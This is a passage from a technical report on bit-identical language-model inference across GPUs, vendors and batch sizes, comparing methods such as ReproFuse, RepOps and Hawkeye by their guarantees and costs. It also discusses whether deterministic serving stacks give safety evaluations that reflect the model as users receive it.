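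| Use the same settings for any batch of 1 to 64 requests | Up to 25 percent slower than retuning for each small batch |

Avoiding tensor cores is by far the most expensive rule. LayerCast pays the same price, because its FP32 multiplications don't use tensor cores either.

In all seven test multiplications, the A100, L40S and H100 gave bitwise identical results. ReproFuse was also faster than LayerCast in every complete test, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.43 on the A100 and H100 and 1.6 to 3.1 on the L40S. The L40S has the slowest memory of the three, so it gained the most from reading less data.

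ReproFuse does not cover attention, the encoding of token positions, normalisation or token selection. The engine's usual FP32 code handles these steps and can differ between chips. Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, this changed one answer, which Qwen3-4B gave to a GSM8K question on the H100. Cooper and colleagues traced the change to the attention kernel. The final number in the answer was the same.

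That result overstates how exact ReproFuse is. The gap between the two highest-scoring tokens was bitwise identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4 percent of positions, but the H100 matched the other chips at only 9.6 percent. Complete answers from an H100 therefore still match those from the other chips mainly because the remaining differences are tiny, as with LayerCast. A kernel that fixes the order of addition in attention would remove the one source of disagreement the team found.

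### Across manufacturers and processors

In principle, ReproFuse's rules should work on any chip that performs IEEE multiply-adds correctly, but Cooper and colleagues call getting identical results on different manufacturers' chips an open problem. Microsoft's RepDL (2023) was an early attempt to solve this problem. *Verde* (2025) describes RepDL as the first open-source set of neural-network operations made reproducible by controlling the order of arithmetic. The AI company Gensyn extended the idea to language models in its RepOps library.

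RepOps lets a GPU calculate different entries of a matrix product in parallel, but adds the terms of each entry in sequence. It also has its own versions of functions such as exp and cos. Each Verde test used FP32 on a single Nvidia GPU. With RepOps, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58 percent longer than with ordinary FP32 on an A100, and 218 percent longer on an older T4. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98 percent longer on an A100. If FP32 takes twice as long as BF16, the larger model would take about four times as long with RepOps as it normally does in BF16.

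In return, two parties who get different results can find where the results diverged. Each party publishes a checksum for every operation. A referee finds the first pair of checksums that don't match and recalculates only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the memory and computing needed to repeat a whole training step.

Gensyn has since extended RepOps to more hardware. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report identical bits on x86 and ARM processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. To achieve this, RepOps has to match the least capable chip. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes every other processor do the same. They used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat a training step on a home computer and compare the bits. On one machine with eight H100s, training took 12 times as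 long as with standard software in BF16, and about 7 times as long with 8-bit integers.

AMD's GPUs are not on Gensyn's list. No method described here has been shown to give identical language-model results across Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and ordinary processors.

Another method is to compute with integers. Adding them involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a total becomes too large to store. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents an engine that produced identical token scores for a language model on ARM and x86 processors. In a separate test of matrix multiplication, a GPU's results matched an ordinary processor's bit for bit. An evaluator who uses such an engine has to show that the integer version behaves like the original model, because converting the weights can change its answers.

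An auditor can also leave the GPU's calculation unchanged and imitate its arithmetic on another machine. The Hawkeye software from Badash and colleagues took about 50 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to reproduce one 16-bit product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. That product involves 69 billion multiply-adds, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token. At this speed, the weight multiplications would take about 50 minutes for one 500-token answer and about 13 days for 400 such answers. This could be fast enough to investigate a single logged answer, but the auditor would also need to imitate attention exactly, which Hawkeye does not do.

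| Method | What may vary | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReproBLAS | Run, number of processors, CPU | Identical sums | About 4 times as slow on one core |
| Intel's reproducibility mode | Run, CPU model | Identical library results with a fixed number of threads | Loses the newest vector instructions |
| CRlibm | Run, CPU, operating system | Correctly rounded functions | Usually small |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Run, batch | Identical text | 24 to 74 percent less throughput in the tests above |
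| CoRun | Run, batch | Identical text | About 1.7 times as long per decoding step |
| LLM-42 | Run, batch | Identical text for chosen requests | Replays, and some tokens generated twice |
| Tree-based kernels | Run, batch, GPU count | Identical bits | Special kernels for multiplication and all-reduce |
| LayerCast | Run, batch, GPU count, Nvidia GPU type | None, but text rarely differs | Reads weights at FP32 size |
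| ReproFuse | Run, batch up to 64, Nvidia GPU type | Identical linear layers | No tensor cores, but faster than LayerCast |
| RepOps | Run, GPU type, vendor (Nvidia or Apple), CPU | Identical bits | Inference 58 to 218 percent slower than FP32 |
| Integer engine | Run, CPU type | Identical token scores | Model must be converted to integers |
| Hawkeye | Auditor can use a CPU | Identical matrix products | About 50 seconds per large product |

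### Whether a deterministic test describes the deployed model

Companies rarely use these methods to serve users. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead may be why such modes are largely confined to debugging and verification. An evaluator who uses one may therefore get repeatable results from a system configured differently from the one that serves users.

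Suppose a company's ordinary service always gives a harmful answer to 44 of 400 harmful requests. Another 8 are near-ties that go either way with equal chance, and the service always refuses the rest. Users then receive 48 harmful answers on average, a rate of 12 percent. A deterministic stack gives each of the 8 near-ties the same result every time. The rate measured on it can be anywhere from 11 to 13 percent and will typically be within about 0.4 points of the true average, which is a small error for most purposes. Results for single requests can be much more misleading, because a request that succeeds half the time on the ordinary service may appear completely safe however often the evaluator repeats the test.

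Determinism doesn't correct mistakes in the setup either. An engine that adds a second start token to every prompt will produce the same distorted score each time. In agentic tests, a slower engine may also make the model run out of time on tasks it would complete on the company's service.

The main argument for forcing identical results is that a repeatable test can separate real changes from noise, which is why Cooper and colleagues want identical outputs for automated software tests. Suppose a company updates its engine and reruns 400 requests. If 2 percent of verdicts normally flip between runs, about 8 will differ even if the update had no effect. On a deterministic stack none should differ, so a single changed token shows that the update altered the calculation. Kadadekar used the same reasoning to trace refusal flips to the batch.

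This reply is weaker when the model changes. A new checkpoint slightly shifts nearly all token scores, so some near-ties will resolve differently even if the model is no more or less likely to refuse overall. With a deterministic stack, the evaluator knows that the new weights caused those flips, but still needs a paired test to decide whether they amount to a change in behaviour.

The objection is also more serious for some methods than for others. LayerCast and ReproFuse change the arithmetic of a model that users normally get in BF16. LLM-42 and CoRun mostly keep the service's kernels and number format and control only the batch size, so their answers are close to what a user could have received. Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the uses that need exact repeatability. If a company offered LLM-42's per-request option, an outside evaluator could send each prompt once with the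 option on, to get an answer that others can reproduce. The evaluator could then send it many times with the option off, to estimate how often users would get a harmful answer.
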